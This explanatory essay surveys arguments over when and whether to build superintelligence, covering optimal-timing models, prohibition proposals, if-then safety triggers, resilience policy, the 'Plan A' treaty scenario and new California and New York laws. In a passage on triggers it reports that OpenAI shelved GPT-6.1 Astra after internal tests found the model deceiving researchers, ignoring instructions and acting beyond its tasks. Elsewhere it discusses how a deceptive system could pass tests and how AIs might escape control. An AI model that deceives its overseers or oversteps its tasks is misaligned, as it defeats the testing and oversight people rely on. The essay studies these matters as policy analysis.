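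Ruth gains less from waiting as the risk shrinks, and after about fourteen and a half years she would stop waiting too. So if she came to expect AI in fifteen years instead of five, she would oppose a further delay, even though she hadn't changed her mind about AI's dangers or about preparation.

The model assumes that preparation happens by itself as the years pass, which is too optimistic. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates the danger of operating a model for another month from the danger of training a stronger one. If a company takes longer to make the same progress, the danger from training stays the same and the danger from operation grows. A slowdown therefore raises the total risk unless people use the time to make the models safer.

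Gan takes his starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, which imagines an 18-month transition from the automated coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In its worked example, the transition has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control, or about 40% if outside assessors cap the risk that each company may take. Working backwards from those two figures, Gan finds that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

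He then asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 5% in any month and to delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as that estimate, no plan can meet both limits, even if companies use every chip for safety. At 69%, one plan meets both. Companies spend a year on safety research alone, then follow the development path they would have taken anyway, with all spare computing power still going to safety. That leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service for two and a half years.

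A regulator would therefore need to know how productive safety research is, and Gan points out that nobody has measured its productivity in terms of danger removed. His 8.3% follows from the AI Futures Project's guesses and is no more reliable than they are, so Ruth and Sam could both read his paper and still disagree.

### What a year of waiting costs

In the advisers' model, waiting is risky because something else might go wrong first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead counts the people who die of ordinary causes during the delay. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who has to decide when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may not live that long.

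Bostrom limits the analysis to people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Compared with never launching, launching now with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

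Bostrom then allows for waiting. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work lowers it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most years of life on average is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With Ruth's beliefs, the formula gives about seven years. With Sam's, it gives no wait at all. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

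| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

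Long waits are best only when the risk is high and safety work is moderately effective. Very effective safety work finishes too quickly to need a long wait, and waiting achieves little if the work barely reduces the risk.

Bostrom calls this pattern robust, and it is when safety work is fast. With a 50% risk today and half of the remaining risk removed each year, the best wait is 3.9 years whether or not people value future years less than present ones. But if safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, discounting the future at 3% a year changes the best wait from none to 29 years. So for someone who shares Sam's doubts about safety research, the best wait depends heavily on how much they discount the future, a preference that has nothing to do with AI.

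The model also overestimates how many people would die during short waits. At a constant yearly death rate of one in forty, about 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. Most people die old, so in a population with an average of 40 years left, relatively few die in the first decade. With realistic death rates, many of the waits in the table would be longer. Bostrom may not have settled how strongly to state his conclusion that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. He calls this "clear" in the paper on his website but "plausible" in the version he posted for discussion.

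In a more elaborate model, Bostrom lets the pace of safety work vary. He expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns once the first systems capable of AGI exist, because researchers can then study those systems and use their help. In many of his scenarios, the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

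A pause that late has to be timed well. In Gan's scenario, half the capability gains and three-quarters of the danger come in the last three months of the 18-month climb, so a company that stopped three months later than it meant to would already have taken most of the risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. For people who care about everyone who might ever live, deaths during a delay matter much less than the loss of the whole future, and the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys that future first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, rather than the 1% in the advisers' model, Sam's best wait is about 148 years. Under Bostrom's formula, Sam would launch at once, because nobody alive today would survive such a wait. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can in theory be best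 for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction.

Häggström also objects that the calculation ignores what people want. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer to live to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He finds it shockingly elitist that the paper never mentions consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

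In the discussion below his post, Bostrom answered similar criticisms. He wrote that he doesn't believe only existing people count, but that this view may be part of a more plausible one and is worth working out separately. He added that an analysis of a patient's options can inform the patient's decision without taking it away. One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's defence works for the mathematics but less well for the motto, which reads like advice even though he writes that the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

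Binder concludes from his model that spreading safety techniques may not always lower the risk, because people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be right for humanity. Suppose a ruler would launch a superintelligence with a 20% chance of killing everyone, but not one with a 50% chance. A technique that cuts the risk from 50% to 20% would then lead the ruler to launch, so preparation would make superintelligence arrive sooner and the world less safe.

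Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. "Much slower" got 5% of the answers, "somewhat slower" 30%, "current speed" 27%, "somewhat faster" 23% and "much faster" 16%. Slightly more people wanted faster progress (39%) than slower (35%), but most didn't want a drastic change in either direction.

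Answering "faster" doesn't show that a researcher is relaxed about AI, since Sam might well give that answer and Ruth might not. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry that rivals would overtake whoever slowed down. Respondents agreed much more about preparation. 70% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016.

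### Whether to build it at all

In one case in Bostrom's full table, with a 99% risk today and no safety progress, the best time to launch is never. Many people consider never launching a serious option rather than an extreme case. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence, which had almost 65,000 signatures by the time of the institute's newsletter that month. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

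The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence* includes the full one-sentence statement. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence and lift the ban only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

A fourth question is whether people should build superintelligence at all. The "if ever" in the timing question covers only whether they will. A person could consistently think that superintelligence is very likely to arrive by 2040 and that nobody should build it.

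How long such a prohibition would last depends on how well preparation works. The statement gives no figure for "safely", so suppose scientists would accept a 1% risk. The risk falls from 40% to 1% in 35 years on Ruth's assumptions and in 367 years on Sam's. Both could sign the statement, but Ruth would be asking for a long delay and Sam for what amounts to a permanent ban.

The second condition covers much of what Häggström means by consent, since the public might refuse even a safe superintelligence. In a poll that campaigners published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% agreed with a prohibition on these terms and 9% disagreed. But the question combined the ban with its two reassuring conditions, so we can't tell from it how many people would support a ban that might last for centuries.

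Bostrom gives the case against a prohibition by listing ways that attempts to pause AI could backfire. If only some countries joined, development could continue in the least cooperative ones or in secret programmes. If every country joined and enforced the ban tightly, there would be nowhere left to build superintelligence, so a temporary ban might become permanent, and the system for enforcing it might grow into a worldwide tyranny. A national ban with an exemption for the military could move the work out of public view and make a coup easier. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, ending it could cause a sudden leap that would be more dangerous than steady progress.

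Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these possibilities is. The first two can't both happen in full, since one needs a weak agreement and the other a strong one, but only a narrow range of enforcement would avoid both. He lists these dangers separately from the loss of time itself, which by his way of counting leads to deaths every day.

The statement's conditions for lifting the ban answer the worry about permanence only if people can meet them. If Bostrom is right that safety research speeds up once researchers have the real system to study, a ban could hold back the progress that would justify lifting it. The signatories can reply that they want to prohibit only superintelligence, so researchers could keep learning from weaker systems.

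Whether countries would agree to ban superintelligence depends partly on competition between them. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build it. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, they will be able to see it in existing systems. The chance of a ban would then also depend on timing, because an abrupt arrival would leave less time to convince people.

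### Which work to do first

Tegmark argued that safety work should start at once because the problems might take decades to solve. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), thought this was true of some kinds of work but that others should wait.

He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will be like. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. By this argument, the same work would be worth more if done later, when the danger is easier to see.

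Ord then described four reasons to do some work early:

- *Course setting*: if a movement is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner it turns, the less effort it wastes.
- *Self-improvement*: a person who learns a skill early has more years in which to use it.
- *Growth*: an hour spent recruiting people or raising money now could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- *Serial depth*: some research has stages that can't overlap, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

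He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on the first three, and turn to research on specific dangers in later decades. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable. These were rough guesses, but if they were close, what people chose to work on in 2014 mattered far more than how hard they worked. He allowed some exceptions, such as early research that helps show whether a risk is real or persuades other academics to take it seriously.

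Tegmark's argument depends on serial depth, the factor Ord was least sure about. If a problem needs thirty years of consecutive steps, hiring more people later won't help. But the examples Ord knew of, from business, needed a couple of years at most.

Ord's advice also depended on a timeline. He used the median forecast from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most cited researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. His decade for general preparation ended in 2024. By Ord's reasoning, anyone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should now put nearly everything into specific research. Someone who thinks AGI is more likely to come after 2050 could still reasonably spend part of their effort on recruitment and training. Money, political influence and adaptable people are the safest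 investments for anyone unsure which forecast to believe, because they are useful whatever the danger turns out to be.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 also seem to have separated the importance of a problem from the urgency of working on it. Grace and colleagues described the concern that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of the respondents, 54% rated this as at least a very important problem, but they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

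### Power and wisdom

Ruth and Sam's model is a version of Tegmark's race between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it. The arrival date measures how fast power grows, and the fall in risk measures how fast wisdom grows.

People have built powerful technology before without understanding it well enough. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a thermonuclear bomb that American scientists expected to yield 6 megatons yielded 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. A better measurement of that isotope would have warned them, but more wisdom of any other kind probably wouldn't have.

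Wisdom about AI likewise has several parts that can grow separately. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes safety progress, which makes systems safer, from risk evaluation, which tells people how dangerous they are, and capability restraint, the ability to hold back when necessary. A government that was excellent at risk evaluation but hopeless at capability restraint would understand the danger and still fail to hold back.

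Readiness also differs from one danger to another, and a measure against one can make another worse. Teaching AI to obey its operators makes it less likely to escape human control, but also more useful to an operator planning a coup. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that better obedience cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% and raises the chance of a coup from 5% to 15%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one happening falls only from 24% to 19%. Readiness differs between institutions too, and a bank may be ready for AI-assisted fraud years before a health ministry is ready for AI-assisted pathogens. Gan and Bostrom leave out all of this when they give each date a single level of risk, and so does the advisers' model.

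AI's power isn't a single quantity, because its abilities are so uneven, and some of those abilities help with safety. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce research results about 20% of the time on one benchmark, and that fifteen months later AI systems had nearly solved it. A system that can reproduce research results can help make AI more powerful or make it safer.

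AI may already be helping with safety. Gan cites Amodei's argument that safety researchers get far more done with current models than they could a few years ago. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator can rely on.

The help is also likely to be uneven. Reproducing a published result has a known answer, so a system can check whether it has succeeded. Nobody can yet check in the same way whether a superintelligence would keep behaving well once people could no longer correct it.

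Whether such help makes the world safer depends on how much it speeds up each kind of work. Suppose that without it, advanced AI would arrive in ten years, and Ruth would expect a 14% risk. If the help doubles the speed of both capability research and preparation, advanced AI arrives in five years, but with ten years' worth of preparation done, so the risk is still 14%. If it makes capability research four times as fast and preparation only twice as fast, advanced AI arrives in two and a half years with five years' worth of preparation done, and the risk is 24%.

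Tegmark can accept all of these objections and still reply that his image describes a real lag. Amodei compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like giant who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that four years ago AI could hardly produce a line of code that made sense, and that it now writes most of the code the leading AI companies use. Few legislatures have changed how they work nearly as much in that time.

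Wisdom can lag behind power even if neither is a single quantity. For each danger, people could compare the date when AI makes it possible with the date when the relevant safeguard is ready. They would then find many separate gaps rather than a single race, and in some cases the safeguard would come first. The gaps are likely to be widest where the safeguard depends on elections, court cases or treaties, because AI can't speed these up as much as it speeds up research. If a law takes three years to pass, AI will make three years' worth of progress in that time at the normal pace, and six years' worth if research runs twice as fast.

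## What can be done in advance when the answers are unknown?

If a law takes three years to pass, legislators have to start on it before they know whether they will need it. Most AI researchers would probably support an early start, since 70% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more.

People who can't wait for better forecasts can prepare for a range of scenarios, agree on test results that will trigger safety measures, make society better able to absorb shocks, or choose a future they want and work backwards from it.

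### Preparing for a range of scenarios

Aaronson and Barak matched a style of regulation to each of their five worlds, but this helps a government only if it knows which world it is in. Scenario planners assume that nobody knows, so they list the futures that matter, work out what would help in each, and divide the available effort among them.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely good enough, and the main dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts of power between countries. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so they should not build one.

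Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios. In the optimistic ones, Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers, and in the pessimistic ones it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and "sound the alarm". It wanted better ways to make AI safe and to measure its safety. Measurement is useful in every scenario, since people need evidence before they trust a safe system or give up on a dangerous one.

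A small table of invented scores shows why a list of scenarios isn't enough to decide what to do. Each figure in brackets is a policy's *regret*, meaning how far its score falls below the best policy's score in that future.

| Policy | Safety is easy | Safety is hard | Safety is impossible | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 (0) | 30 (40) | 0 (40) | 0 | 40 |
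| Careful development | 80 (20) | 70 (0) | 10 (30) | 10 | 30 |
| Halt | 40 (60) | 40 (30) | 40 (0) | 40 | 60 |

The halt has the best worst case, because it never scores below 40. Careful development has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 30 points behind the best policy. Maximising the expected score requires probabilities, and could favour any of the three policies. If safety has an 80% chance of being easy, 15% of being hard and 5% of being impossible, full speed wins with 84.5 points, against 75 for careful development and 40 for the halt. If the chances are 10%, 30% and 60%, the halt wins with 40 points, against 35 for careful development and 19 for full speed. Two governments could therefore agree on all the scores and probabilities and still adopt opposite policies, because one maximises the expected score and the other the worst-case score.

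The rule of keeping regret small, which may appeal to people who don't trust their probabilities, can change its recommendation when a policy it would never recommend is added to the list. Suppose someone proposes a reckless policy, with no safety work, that scores 130 if safety is easy and 0 otherwise. The rule rejects this policy because its largest regret is 70. But the policy raises the best score in the easy future, which leaves careful development 50 points behind there. The recommendation therefore switches from careful development to full speed, whose largest regret is still 40. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extreme option to get a different one recommended.

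The case for careful development also depends on its score of 10 when safety is impossible, which represents the chance that a careful developer discovers the danger and warns everyone in time. If that score were 0, careful development's largest regret would be 40, no better than full speed's. Anthropic wrote that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. It therefore chose to assume that it may be in such a scenario unless it has sufficient evidence otherwise. That is sensible, but it obliges the company to say, before it trains each new model, what evidence would be sufficient.

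Anthropic called its approach a portfolio, and the main objection is that the comparison with investing only partly holds. Although a company can spread its research over many techniques, some of which can succeed where others fail, it has to make a single decision about whether to build the most advanced models, and building them may be right in one future and disastrous in another. Anthropic replied that many of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers using far less advanced models can't do the necessary safety research.

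Anthropic also acknowledged that such safety research could speed up dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. By November 2026, METR estimated, the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. A safety-minded developer that joins the leaders in order to study their systems may end up determining how fast the field advances.

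### Setting triggers

In the same 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Such a level is a *trigger*, a stated condition that sets off an agreed safety measure whenever it is met. An *if-then commitment* pairs a trigger with a safety measure: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the developer must have certain safeguards ready, and must otherwise wait. To write one, a developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, designs a test for it, chooses the passing score, and lists the safeguards it will need by the time a model passes. A company collects these commitments in a document called a *safety framework*.

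People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what should trigger a response. Someone who expects it in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2090 can sign the same commitment, because the sceptic thinks the commitment will require almost nothing for decades. A rule that took effect on a fixed date would come too late if progress were fast and waste money if it were slow.

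The trigger has to be below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. If an ability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six, a model could be 2.8 times as able at one test as at the last. The developer would then have to set the trigger at about a third of the dangerous level.

Anthropic published its commitments in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It had not established that the model had done so, and a cautious trigger should not require that. But in February 2026, *Time* reported, the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that a pause by one developer would do little good while its competitors carried on.

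Test results can stop a release, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, though, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

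These tests measured the model's behaviour, whereas most if-then commitments set thresholds for capabilities. OpenAI still stopped the release because of the results, at a time when it was bringing out new models every few weeks and had strong commercial reasons to continue. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on bad results when it is expensive to do so.

It is much weaker evidence that the tests are good enough. OpenAI's researchers noticed this model's attempts to deceive them, but a better deceiver would have passed. Repeated testing makes the problem worse. Suppose a company's training method keeps producing untrustworthy models, and its tests catch 90% of them. If the company retrains and tests again after each failure, the chance that one of the first five models passes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests away from the people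 who do the retraining, and by letting outsiders run their own tests.

The commitment's trigger would have to cover internal use as well as release, because a model can contribute to an intelligence explosion inside an AI company without ever being released.

### Building resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into strengthening society's defences rather than restricting AI companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations have to rearrange their work around it. They would like governments to speed up adoption with training, open data and clear rules on liability.

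Narayanan and Kapoor think that disagreement about AI's future will last, and they reject two common ways of dealing with it. One is compromise, which they think is unlikely to work because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power in those companies. The other is to estimate the probability of each outcome and add up the harms and benefits. A car insurer can estimate probabilities from records of past accidents, and a poker player can do so from the make-up of the deck, but nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. The same criticism applies to the scores in a regret table.

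They recommend *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. A good policy, on this view, should help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind it are wrong. They sort the options into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, with research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical experts in government
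- direct precautions, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and control over it widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

They call policies in the first three groups "no regret". The label is a little generous, because a policy can help in every future and still use money that would have done more good elsewhere. In the regret table, careful development scores above zero in all three futures but falls up to 30 points short of the best option.

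Policies in the last group would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. That is possible with competition policy, but a government can't recall an openly released model once people around the world have copied it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), is computer security. In the internet's early years, self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, building safer browsers, testing software automatically and getting better at issuing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far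 faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have. Narayanan and Kapoor want the same approach to biological weapons. An attacker who gets advice from an AI still needs materials and equipment, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks. Thompson thinks AI is different from earlier technologies because its new abilities surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such restrictions would gain only a few months, since openly available models are months behind the best ones. To gain more time, they argue, a government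 would have to control which models and research people may share, and it would need further powers as the technology spread.

They concede that a few months can help defenders prepare. A hospital with three months to repair its systems before criminals get a new hacking tool is much better off than one with no warning. Short restrictions therefore seem to support resilience more than they compete with it.

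Resilience is less useful against disasters from which nobody recovers. Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI takeover a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability could be zero and that research may be able to show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements ruled out a collision. They also expect companies to test each system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that shoplifted when sent to buy paperclips would not get a more responsible job.

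OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra fits this account fairly well, since testing caught the bad behaviour before the product reached anyone. But a system that behaves well in minor tasks because it is waiting for an important one would pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine how a system works internally and add further safeguards. They may be right, but their argument depends on technical progress that hasn't happened yet, as does Anthropic's hope for its intermediate scenarios.

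Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US government is not known for being good at this. But a president can restrict a few companies with one order, which is tempting even if it works less well. In their 2026 essay, they observed that the federal government had yet to take concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and outside audits.

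### Work that can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make many of the same recommendations but expect far less time to carry them out. To show how a century of progress in under ten years would affect decision-making, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Resilient institutions need time to notice a harm and adapt to it, and at that speed another harm might occur before they have adapted.

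MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some work on problems other than AI safety has to be done early. Some people would leave all of it until later, because if superintelligence turns against people, their other plans won't matter, and if it doesn't, it can solve the other problems for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some kinds of work. For example, if AI will soon search for new drugs much faster than people can, extra manual searching today adds little.

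Some dangers would arrive before the superintelligence that could help with them. A group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control any superintelligence that might have restored the balance. Treaties can take years to negotiate. The politicians and executives who will be in charge may already be in their jobs. Early rules can also last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had been in force for nearly sixty years.

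Another reason to act in advance is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. For example, the United States and China could each promise that, if it builds superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose a country can exchange a 20% chance of getting everything for a guaranteed 20% share. If the value of a share is the square root of its percentage, so that the first few per cent matter most, the guaranteed share is worth about 4.5 and the gamble is worth 2 (a 20% chance of 10). The country therefore gains by agreeing to share beforehand, but once it has won, it has nothing to gain from sharing.

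The bargain must also bind a winner who may be strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could one day enforce treaties reliably, but the two countries would have to sign before they had such a system, and trust each other to install it.

Ord thought people should put off specific research because distant dangers are hard to make out. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly meet this objection by recommending work that improves decisions in general. For example, governments could remove the procurement rules that stop officials from using advanced AI, and officials could learn now when to trust its advice. This would help with problems nobody has thought of yet. *Radical Optionality* makes a related case for keeping options open. It argues that governments should prepare for a broad range of scenarios because transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years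 and its effects are profoundly uncertain. But a government with the power to stop a dangerous project can also use it against a harmless one, which is a large part of what worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Working back from a chosen future

The other approaches don't specify a goal. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a future the group would like and how governments could reach it. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the reasoning as being that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

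Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing but is not listed as an author, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. Neither trusts the other, so the agreement has to hold even if both try to cheat.
2. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They also trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them.
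3. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. They put huge numbers of these AIs to work on making superintelligence safe, in data centres built to stop them from escaping.
5. Around 2040, when people are very sure that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear launches. Superintelligence follows.

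Like Ruth in the two-adviser model, the planners think waiting is worthwhile only for a time. Treaties don't last for ever. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived for two years, and the last US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The planners also calculate that a country using the hidden 1.5% of chips could reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and inspectors could never detect it.

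The most serious technical objection is that the plan would make its own failure more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The agreement pauses software progress from about 2030, but computing power still grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about two weeks (25 times as fast). After a collapse in 2040, it would take less than a day.

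The planners would address this problem by letting each country destroy the other's computers. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular messages from the rival country. If either side broke the agreement, the other would withhold the messages and bomb the data centres.

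Forethought doubts that either country would bomb the other's data centres for cheating. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the other to strike back. Here, the same fear would protect the cheat. If America cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the bombing without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would mean trusting AI with military force years before the plan intends to.

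Its other suggestion is easier to accept. Governments could stop building chips and let software improve slowly, and if that proved unsafe, they could add computing power later. Removing computing power would mean destroying factories and data centres that people had come to depend on. Even so, Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A and is unsure which version is safer.

Other critics think the plan doesn't go far enough. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that somebody will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, which would make control of data centres useless. He wanted governments to ban researchers from sharing such ideas. A member of the project replied that a ban would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. He added that "Plan S", a fuller halt that the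 scenario describes more briefly, might even be better than Plan A.

The politics may be harder than the engineering. In the scenario, American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as they normally would. One reader of the announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China in the way the plan requires, and thought a simpler, more drastic idea, such as taking over the AI companies, would be more popular. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz expects most people to skip the document and reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China.

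Alexander defends Plan A by arguing that a plan can be useful even if nobody follows it. Governments tend to make big changes in a crisis, and they take up whatever ideas are ready. He also hopes people will use Plan A as a minimum standard, and ask anyone with a different proposal where that proposal would lead. Parts of Plan A are worth doing in any case. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take a year or two to develop, and almost any agreement between countries that distrust each other would need it.

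### What California and New York require

The first American state laws on the most advanced AI mainly use triggers and add some resilience. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

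SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models, say what they will do when a model reaches them, and follow what they have published. It doesn't set a level of ability at which a company has to stop, and a company can lower its own standard if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Because the state enforces thresholds that the companies choose, this part of the law would have prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra only if OpenAI's own framework ruled it out.

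Narayanan and Kapoor list incident reports and whistleblower protection among the measures that help whatever happens. A legislator could vote for both whether they expect superintelligence by 2030 or never. But a legislator who expects it by 2030 would have reason to find these measures slow. If Forethought's figures for 2033 are right, an intelligence explosion could be over in about two weeks, before an incident report with an ordinary 15-day deadline was due.

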